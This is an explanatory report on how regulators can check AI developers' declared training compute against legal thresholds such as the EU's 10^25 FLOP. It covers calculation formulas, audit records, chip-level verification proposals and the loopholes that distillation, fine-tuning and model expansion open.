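# Checking compliance with AI training-compute thresholds: chip tracking, outside testing of public models, and evasion

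## What compute thresholds require and what there is to check

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and South Korea set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. These laws rely mostly on developers to calculate their own training compute and say so if it exceeds the threshold. A regulator who wants to verify this has to check the figures developers give and look for developers who should have given one but did not.

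### What training compute measures

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the developer feeds it data, which for a language model is mostly text, and a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the model's predictions better match the data. A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic for each piece of data, so the total arithmetic grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

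FLOP counts work done, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which gives the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example with the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a theoretical peak of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach the EU's line, and 10,000 would need about a year to reach California's. (These are minimum times, since real training runs fall short of the theoretical peak.)

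Lawmakers care about this number because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas that relate compute to a model's error on data it has not seen. That error falls fairly smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. The law-journal article gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before scores jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing performance is often what matters, because a sum is either right or wrong.

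So training compute gives a fair estimate of a model's general capability, but a poor one of whether it has a particular dangerous skill. The estimate also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The same article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

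### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler accept most of this but still defend compute as a first filter. Direct estimates of a model's risk, or tests of what it can do, would track danger better, but they are much harder to produce and are available only once the model exists. Users can't be counted until the model is released. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it before anyone outside uses the model. Outsiders can also verify it without seeing proprietary details. For instance, the company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used even if it knows nothing about the model's design. Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold leaves most small firms and universities out of scope.

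They want the filter only to identify models that need a closer look. What a developer must do about a model over the line would then depend on capability evaluations and risk assessments. Two years later, Sexton (2026) took a similar view in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, arguing that training compute is a workable proxy for the most advanced models, but that definitions have to be kept up to date and take capability into account.

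The point about outside verification needs more caution than the rest. Heim and Koessler offer it as a property of compute and a reason to choose it, which is some way short of showing that anyone has carried out such a check on an unwilling developer. (Whether developers can get round the count by training differently is a separate dispute.)

### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Line | Main duties above it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
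|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; some older models have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protections; further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
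| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus two other conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks; set up a risk-management system; submit the results to the science minister | In force since 22 January 2026; investigations mostly on hold |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Disclosures and incident reports; published safety frameworks if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

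The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can handle a wide range of tasks, matches the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue otherwise when it notifies the Commission. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, making it subject to the same duties, if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

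In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the 10^25 compute threshold in Article 51 and the two-week deadline in Article 52. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents and access to models. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so until then an older model may legally have no file for a checker to inspect.

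The American thresholds are all in state law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models. Brookings lists the law's main duties as safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protections. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, but it is not yet in force. Davis Polk gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

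New York's amendments also changed the definition of a "large frontier developer", the kind with the heaviest duties. The original Act based it on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new test is revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the same as California's. Compute still determines which models count as frontier models, so a checker will need to know both a developer's revenue and how much compute it used for training.

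Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Latham & Watkins describes as substantially modelled on the other two. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. They cover developers' safety practices, not the compute figure.

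Congress could override all of this but has not done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June. A Senate draft followed in September, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that it would also override state AI laws.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies had to notify the government of any ongoing or planned development of a model above it, and report how they protected the model's parameters and what their adversarial tests had found. Heim and Koessler point out that the order also imposed a reporting duty on anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain speed, whatever they used it for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

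Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Seoul law firm, lists three conditions that must all hold for South Korea's clause to apply: 10^26 FLOP or more, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. A model can therefore pass 10^26 FLOP and still fall outside the clause. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, adds that the Korean ministry is generally deferring fact-finding investigations for at least the first year. The government revised the Act's enforcement decree in July, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as procurement and support for startups. In September the Korean journalist 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, still gave the threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

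### Two claims to verify

A regulator may have to verify that a particular model is below the compute threshold. It may also have to verify that developers have reported every model above the threshold. These two tasks require quite different evidence.

A regulator checking a particular model knows the product and the company, and has a compute figure to test. The developer may not have stated that figure, since a developer that thinks its model is below the 10^25 threshold sends no notification. In the EU, the regulator can usually still ask for it, because providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's FAQ says includes the computing resources used.

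There is an awkward exception for open-source models. Their providers need not keep that documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, and whether the Act presumes such risk depends on the very figure the regulator wants to check. A developer who puts the figure too low will also conclude that it owes no paperwork. (The regulator does at least have the model itself, which anyone can download and examine.)

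Checking that nobody has left a model out is much harder, because a company that trained a large model and told no one has no file at the AI Office and perhaps no product on sale. However many honest declarations the regulator receives, they can't prove that none is missing. To get close to proof, the regulator would have to account for all the computing capacity that could have hosted such a training run and show that it was used for something else. In the A100 example, the European threshold would mean checking every group of 1,000 chips that could have run for a year, every group of 2,000 that could have run for six months, and smaller groups that could have worked together. With faster chips, those numbers would be lower.

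When the Korean law took effect, the government believed that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met its criteria for high-performance AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). This claim covers every AI developer in the world, and the article gives no figures to support it.

Confirming that a model is above the threshold does not establish that its developer had to report it. The EU Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models made solely for scientific research. But the Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, so it can include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service the company sells. A regulator who finds a large undeclared training run therefore also has to find out what the developer did with the resulting model. If the Act covers the model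 and the model presents systemic risk, Article 52 lets the Commission designate it as a systemic-risk model without waiting for a notification.

Evidence on both claims comes from the same few sources. The developer's own records give the most direct account of a training run, but the developer controls them. Chip sales show who has acquired enough hardware to pass a threshold. Cloud providers, which rent out computing, know how much each customer used and when. A site large enough for such a run needs buildings, electricity and cooling, which outsiders can often observe. The released model's speed, price and abilities also provide clues, as do its parameters if the developer publishes them.

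## Checking the figure a developer declares

An auditor checking a declared figure first needs to know which computing should be included. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

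The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. The European Commission's download page gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026, but the criterion it describes was already in the 2025 text, so these dates are probably mistakes. The threshold has not changed either. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

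### What goes into the figure

The European Commission generally wants developers to count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and fine-tuning, the later and usually shorter training that specialises the model or improves its behaviour.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. If that data isn't publicly accessible, the computing used to generate it counts, including the computing for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computing for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those 10.

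A developer can also merge several trained models into one, for instance by averaging their parameters. The compute used to train the merged parameters counts towards the new model's total. If the merged models were built from the same base model, adding up their totals would count the base's compute more than once. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting a shared base once.

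The same study recommended leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset whether a model wrote any of it, or which model did. The Commission decided to count the compute for private synthetic data anyway. An auditor therefore has to rely on the developer's own logs of what it generated, because the data itself carries little trace of how it was made.

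There is also a trap in the definitions. The Commission uses a narrower count, covering only computing that directly updates the parameters, to decide whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. The wider count applies to the 10^25 threshold. A developer could give the narrower figure by mistake or on purpose, so an auditor should ask for a breakdown by stage rather than a single total. (The guidelines also list computing that need not count, which gives developers some room to keep the figure low.)

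The total can keep growing after release. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's life, so a model below 10^25 at launch could cross that threshold a year later through further training.

### When the developer has to estimate and report

Developers reserve chips and money for a large training run well before it starts, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, so the notice may be due before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.

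The notification gives the figure in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues wanted more. They recommended that developers calculate the figure in two different ways and submit the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design. The Commission lets developers choose any method. An auditor may start with one number and a short explanation, and have to request the inputs for a second calculation. (The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.)

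The early estimate is useful to an auditor even though it is a forecast. Erben and colleagues think developers can make one with high confidence in the last days or weeks before pre-training, when they have fixed the model's design and committed the chips. Budgets and chip reservations from the same weeks should match it. If the final figure is much lower than the forecast, the developer should be able to explain what changed.

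### Two ways to calculate training compute

The guidelines give two formulas. One starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the training run achieved.

If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

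The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

- P is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model performs two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

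The parameter formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size, so an auditor has to check the active share as well as the total size.

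### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model from 2024, to try both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter formula gives the same total:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the chip formula, Meta's model card, a summary published with the model, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Utilisation was roughly 40% in the main part of pre-training. Chip-hours multiplied by 3,600 give N times L, so:

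(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 16% higher than Meta's figure, but most or all of the gap has innocent explanations. The parameter formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the same passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. When Erben and colleagues included it, they got 4.06 × 10^25. NVIDIA's figure for the model, 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, comes to about 4.1 × 10^25 over the whole training set. The remaining difference could easily come from utilisation. If the chip-hours include restarts or slower stages, average utilisation would be below 40%, and at 37% the chip formula would also give 4.06 × 10^25.

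So a gap of this size is no sign that Meta understated its figure. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models in which the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. They suggest that a gap of more than ten times would be evidence of non-compliance. That test is very loose for a model near the threshold, since a developer that had used 5 × 10^25 could declare 9 × 10^24 and still pass. The comparisons also used figures that developers had chosen to publish, so they show how far apart ordinary estimates can be but are little help in estimating how often the check would catch a false declaration.

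Close agreement between the two formulas can also mislead, because developers usually calculate utilisation partly from the model's design. NVIDIA's formula takes the arithmetic that the design requires for each training step and divides it by the time the step took multiplied by the peak speed of all the chips. If a developer understates the number of parameters, the calculated utilisation falls in proportion, and both formulas give the same wrong answer. For an independent check, an auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as a test of a similar model on the same kind of cluster.

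The auditor doesn't always need a precise utilization rate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. With Meta's chip-hours, that gives between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The whole range is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so the auditor could answer both legal questions about this model from the chip-hours alone.

Two other inputs could cause larger errors. The H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The auditor also has to know which hours belong to which model. Meta's card lists a total of 39.3 million hours for three models, and if all those hours had gone into the largest model, the chip formula would give 5.6 × 10^25 operations.

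### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Suppose a developer arrives at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Thirty per cent of that is 2.7 × 10^24, so the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it. The same problem affects any declared figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. (Rounding to two significant figures matters much less, since it changes a figure by 5% at most.)

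The margin applies to the estimate, and the Act's threshold has no matching tolerance. A model actually trained with 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold even if its developer honestly estimated 9.0 × 10^24. The margin seems to give the developer a defence against the charge that it estimated carelessly.

The Commission allows it because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training has finished. That reason is weaker once the run is over. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its computing costs and efficiency, because so much money is at stake. An auditor who receives a figure of 9.0 × 10^24 should therefore ask for a new count based on what the chips actually did.

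The auditor should also ask how the developer handled each uncertain input. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in them. Honest errors should fall both above and below the true values, so choosing the low end for all three of utilisation, tokens and training time would look suspicious. A higher estimate in an internal budget would be more serious, because the guidelines call for the developer's best judgement and the budget would show that the developer had judged the figure to be higher.

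### Which records to ask for

Erben and colleagues list the records needed for the two formulas: utilisation logs for the whole run, chip specifications, the model's design, token counts, passage lengths and a diagram of the training stages. They would accept totals instead of a separate log for every chip, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and the logs become unwieldy. Bills, electricity readings and saved copies of the model add evidence that is harder to adjust afterwards.

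| Record | What it should show | What a false entry would clash with |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which chips worked on each job, and when | Electricity readings; dates of saved copies |
| Speed and utilisation logs | Tokens processed per second; share of peak speed | Total tokens divided by total training time |
| Electricity readings | How much power the site drew, and for how long | Chip-hours in the job logs |
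| Cloud invoices or chip purchases | How many chips or chip-hours the developer paid for | Job logs that account for far fewer |
| Checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) | The model's size, and its progress at each date | The declared parameter count and training schedule |
| Data records | Tokens used in each stage; all synthetic samples, including discarded ones | Job logs for data generation; size of the stored dataset |

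The Llama figures illustrate these clashes. If another developer did a run of the same size but declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the declared figure would account for only 6.3 million of the 30.8 million chip-hours actually used, assuming 40% utilisation. On 16,384 chips, the number Erben and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 405B, the declared run would have lasted 16 days instead of the actual 78. At the H100's maximum rating of 700 watts, the chips would have used about 4.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of 21.6.

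If the developer reported the real hours, it would have to claim a utilisation of 8%, which is far below the usual range. If it reported the real number of parameters, it would have to claim that the model was trained on only 3.7 trillion tokens. Changing one number isn't enough to make the false figure consistent, and the developer may not control every record that contradicts it, since the electricity supplier keeps its own readings and a cloud provider keeps its own bills.

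Electricity use is the crudest of these checks. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to estimate chip-hours, and the AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A power reading can show that chips were busy when the job logs list them as idle, but not whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. Some of a site's power also goes to cooling.

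A developer might find it easier to mislabel some jobs as another project's than to forge records. The hours, bills and electricity use would still match, so an auditor would need an account of everything the cluster did during the period, with every large block of hours assigned to a named model or project. Each project should have its own checkpoints and data and a plausible need for its hours, and an invented project would probably have little of this evidence.

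Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's figures with one another can't detect fraudulent reporting. The developer supplies all the figures, so it can pass by preparing a complete and consistent set of false ones. They conclude that direct verification would require giving a regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. Fraud is hardest to detect at companies that own their data centres, because there are no cloud provider's records for an auditor to compare with theirs.

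### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would give inspectors evidence from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit assumes a developer that is willing to break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The design works as follows:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally copies the part of the model's parameters that the chip is holding into long-term storage. Shavit calls this copy a weight snapshot. Security features in the hardware confirm that the firmware is running.
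2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every model, containing the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. An inspector examines a random sample of the developer's chips. For each snapshot on them, the developer has to produce the transcript of the training run that it came from.
4. The inspector and the developer re-run parts of that transcript together, to check that this training really leads to the parameters in the snapshot.

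The developer can keep its data and parameters confidential by giving the inspector hashes of them instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The inspector can use the hashes to confirm that the developer hasn't swapped or edited a file since handing them over.

If a transcript passes, the inspector knows how large the model was and how much data it processed, and can calculate the training compute from these figures. The snapshots also help inspectors detect the false labels described above, because a developer that mislabels a job in its own logs still has to explain the parameters that the chips recorded while the job was running.

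The inspector only needs to check a random sample of the chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a hidden run, and each of those 1,000 holds at least one snapshot from it. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of the 1,000, so the chance that a sample of 300 chips misses the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips or use them for longer.

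Re-running training takes a lot of computing, so the inspector repeats only parts of it. Repeating one per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take about 308,000 chip-hours, or 19 hours on the original 16,384 chips. The result won't match the original exactly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. The inspector has to allow for small differences, and a forger could try to keep any discrepancies within that allowance.

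An auditor could use part of this approach today by asking a developer to keep its checkpoints and repeat the training between some of them. If the developer hadn't declared a stage of fine-tuning, the parameters would change between two checkpoints in a way that the declared training couldn't reproduce. The test would miss undeclared compute used to generate synthetic data, because generating data doesn't change the model's parameters. Without snapshots from the chips, the auditor also sees only the training history that the developer chooses to present.

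Shavit described the proposal as a high-level design with open technical problems. One limitation is that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a computation took place without revealing its contents, but Shavit considered them far too slow for the largest training runs.

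Later research has made more progress on the transcripts than on the chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed ways to check whether the training recorded in a transcript produced a given model. One check uses the tendency of a model to do slightly better on data it has just seen, so a checkpoint should do better on the data listed immediately before it. In experiments, these checks caught every previously published method of faking a transcript, though the models tested were far smaller than the ones these laws cover.

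The chip side of the design still needs secure logging on the chips, regular inspections and a complete record of who owns them. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology was not yet available and that a full system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers to work together worldwide. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the ones about compute.

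## Development methods that keep the counted figure low

A developer can accurately declare its training compute and still have a more capable model than that amount of compute would normally produce. Some methods get more ability out of each counted operation, and others move part of the work to computing that the rules don't count. An auditor who has confirmed the figure therefore also needs to know how the developer built the model.

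Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four such methods: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model, and using extra computation when the model answers. These methods are still current, but much of the law has changed. The paper predates the European Commission's guidelines, and the American texts it examines are Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

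### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission's guidelines give examples of computing that developers need not count:

- training the parent model in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers during training
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
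- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and adversarial tests
- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory

The research exclusion probably covers the most computing. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) detail the computing used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The project took 8.34 million chip-hours, not counting data generation, and the final training runs used 18% of them. The rest went to trial runs, comparisons of settings and failures. They also cite an estimate that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies.

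Leaving experiments out of the count is reasonable, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the finished model except what the staff learned. But the exclusion gives a developer that wants a low figure a motive to call early training an experiment. An auditor can test the label by checking whether any parameters or data from the experiment ended up in the released model. If any did, the computing used for the experiment counts toward the total.

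The exclusion for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission included it because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. As worded, though, it seems to cover a developer that generates a dataset, publishes it and then trains on it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also proposes excluding free public resources, but suggests counting any that the developer itself released shortly before the model's development began, for example within six months.

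### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger and stronger. The student can then reach a given level of ability with less training of its own.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the student's training and the computing that generated its private training data. Suppose the student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its data includes 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes only the prediction step, or about two operations per active parameter, so the generation adds:

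2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The counted total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, regardless of how much compute the teacher model's training used. If that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counting it would raise the total to about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total could change if the developer discarded some of the generated tokens or published the dataset. If it kept only one token in ten, it generated 20 trillion tokens, which adds 8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If it published the dataset, the generation might not count, and the total would fall to 3 × 10^24. An auditor should therefore ask for the generation logs before relying on the student's training records.

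When a developer buys answers from another company's model, that company may hold those logs, and the developer may not know how many parameters the model has. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from context and market prices, and an auditor can at least see how much the developer paid.

A developer can also distill from its own model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses to produce a smaller model for sale. They point out that this route depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. A regulator might be able to argue that the teacher's duties also cover the student, as a later version of the same model. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's life, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to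 say where one model ends. But they also exclude the parent's training from the compute count even when parent and student are the same model, and the Commission doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

The Commission chose not to count the training of teacher models, although its earlier draft favoured doing so, according to Casper and colleagues. They call this omission the "distillation loophole" and want developers to count all the compute used to produce the final system, including a teacher's training. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on outputs from R1, a stronger model from the same developer. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out R1's training.

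Pistillo and Villalobos propose two other remedies. One would apply the law to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. The other would divide the threshold by the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to ten times, so the European line for distilled models would be 10^24 and the American one 10^25. (They found no treatment of model reuse in the executive order. SB 1047 might have covered it, but only for copies of models already above 10^26.)

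The tenfold figure is weakly supported. For language models, it is based largely on how much smaller students were than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as good. In the one comparison plotted at equal performance, distillation saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. That would put the European threshold at 4 × 10^24, and the student in the example would fall just below it. The paper does report savings of around ten times for kickstarting and reincarnation, two related techniques that reuse trained models in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Those savings may not carry over to large language models.

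Each remedy also needs facts that may be hard to get. To apply the teacher rule, a regulator has to know the teacher's training compute, which even the student's developer may not know. A lower threshold avoids this problem, but lawmakers would have to specify how much AI-generated text makes a model "distilled", since ordinary web data already contains some.

### Fine-tuning, and the one-third rule

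A developer with a model trained using 8 × 10^24 FLOP could train a larger one from scratch and cross the European threshold of 10^25. It could instead continue training the existing model with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Each amount is below the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

This doesn't work in the EU, because fine-tuning counts towards the total. Earlier American wording was weaker. Executive Order 14110 didn't mention fine-tuning, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already above 10^26 and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25. California's SB 53, now in force, closes most of this gap by including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model.

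Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based the number on DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, where a model's error varied by about 1% by chance. A 2% improvement is therefore large enough to be confident it is real, and the Chinchilla scaling law implies that it takes 14.4% more compute. They wanted a minimum because fine-tuning is extremely common and most of it uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. Hugging Face, an online library, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

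The 15% line measures general ability, so it can miss a large improvement in a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that one method greatly improved performance on specific tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Their proposal is also looser than the European count, which includes all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

The EU applies a different test when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifying company must notify the Commission.

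| Original model | Modification that makes another company the provider |
|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | More than 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | More than about 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 |
| Figure unknown, systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Figure unknown, no systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The last two rows apply only if the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it. Their strictness is sensible because a company that didn't know the figure for the 2 × 10^25 model would have half the limit of one that did, so it would gain nothing by remaining ignorant.

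The other rows of the table show gaps in the rule. A company could put 9 × 10^25 FLOP into modifying the largest model, nine times the European threshold, without becoming its provider. The Commission uses a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. That is true, but a modification that large could still change the model a lot. With the smallest model, a company could add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. The original developer stayed below the threshold and the modifying company stayed below a third of the original compute, so apparently neither has to notify anyone. Counting the combined total whenever a modification takes a model over 10^25 would close this second gap.

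The European Commission expects companies that modify models to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Composer 2, a well-known coding model from the software company Cursor, seems to be one such case. Users spotted references in it to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

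Cursor's modification would then have used about three times the original's compute, or nine times the amount in the one-third rule. The Commission's treatment of reused parameters suggests that the base's training also counts. In that case, the finished model exceeds 10^25 if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24, which an auditor could check with the two formulas from the previous section. But users uncovered that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a company will volunteer which model it built on.

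### Expanding a smaller model

In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch because some of its parameters are already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which training a small model and then expanding it saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. In one comparison, training the small model took 1% of the total, and the expanded model needed about half the compute of an ordinary one to reach the same performance. With the same saving, a model that would normally need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might need about 7.5 × 10^24, and its developer could truthfully declare a figure below the European threshold.

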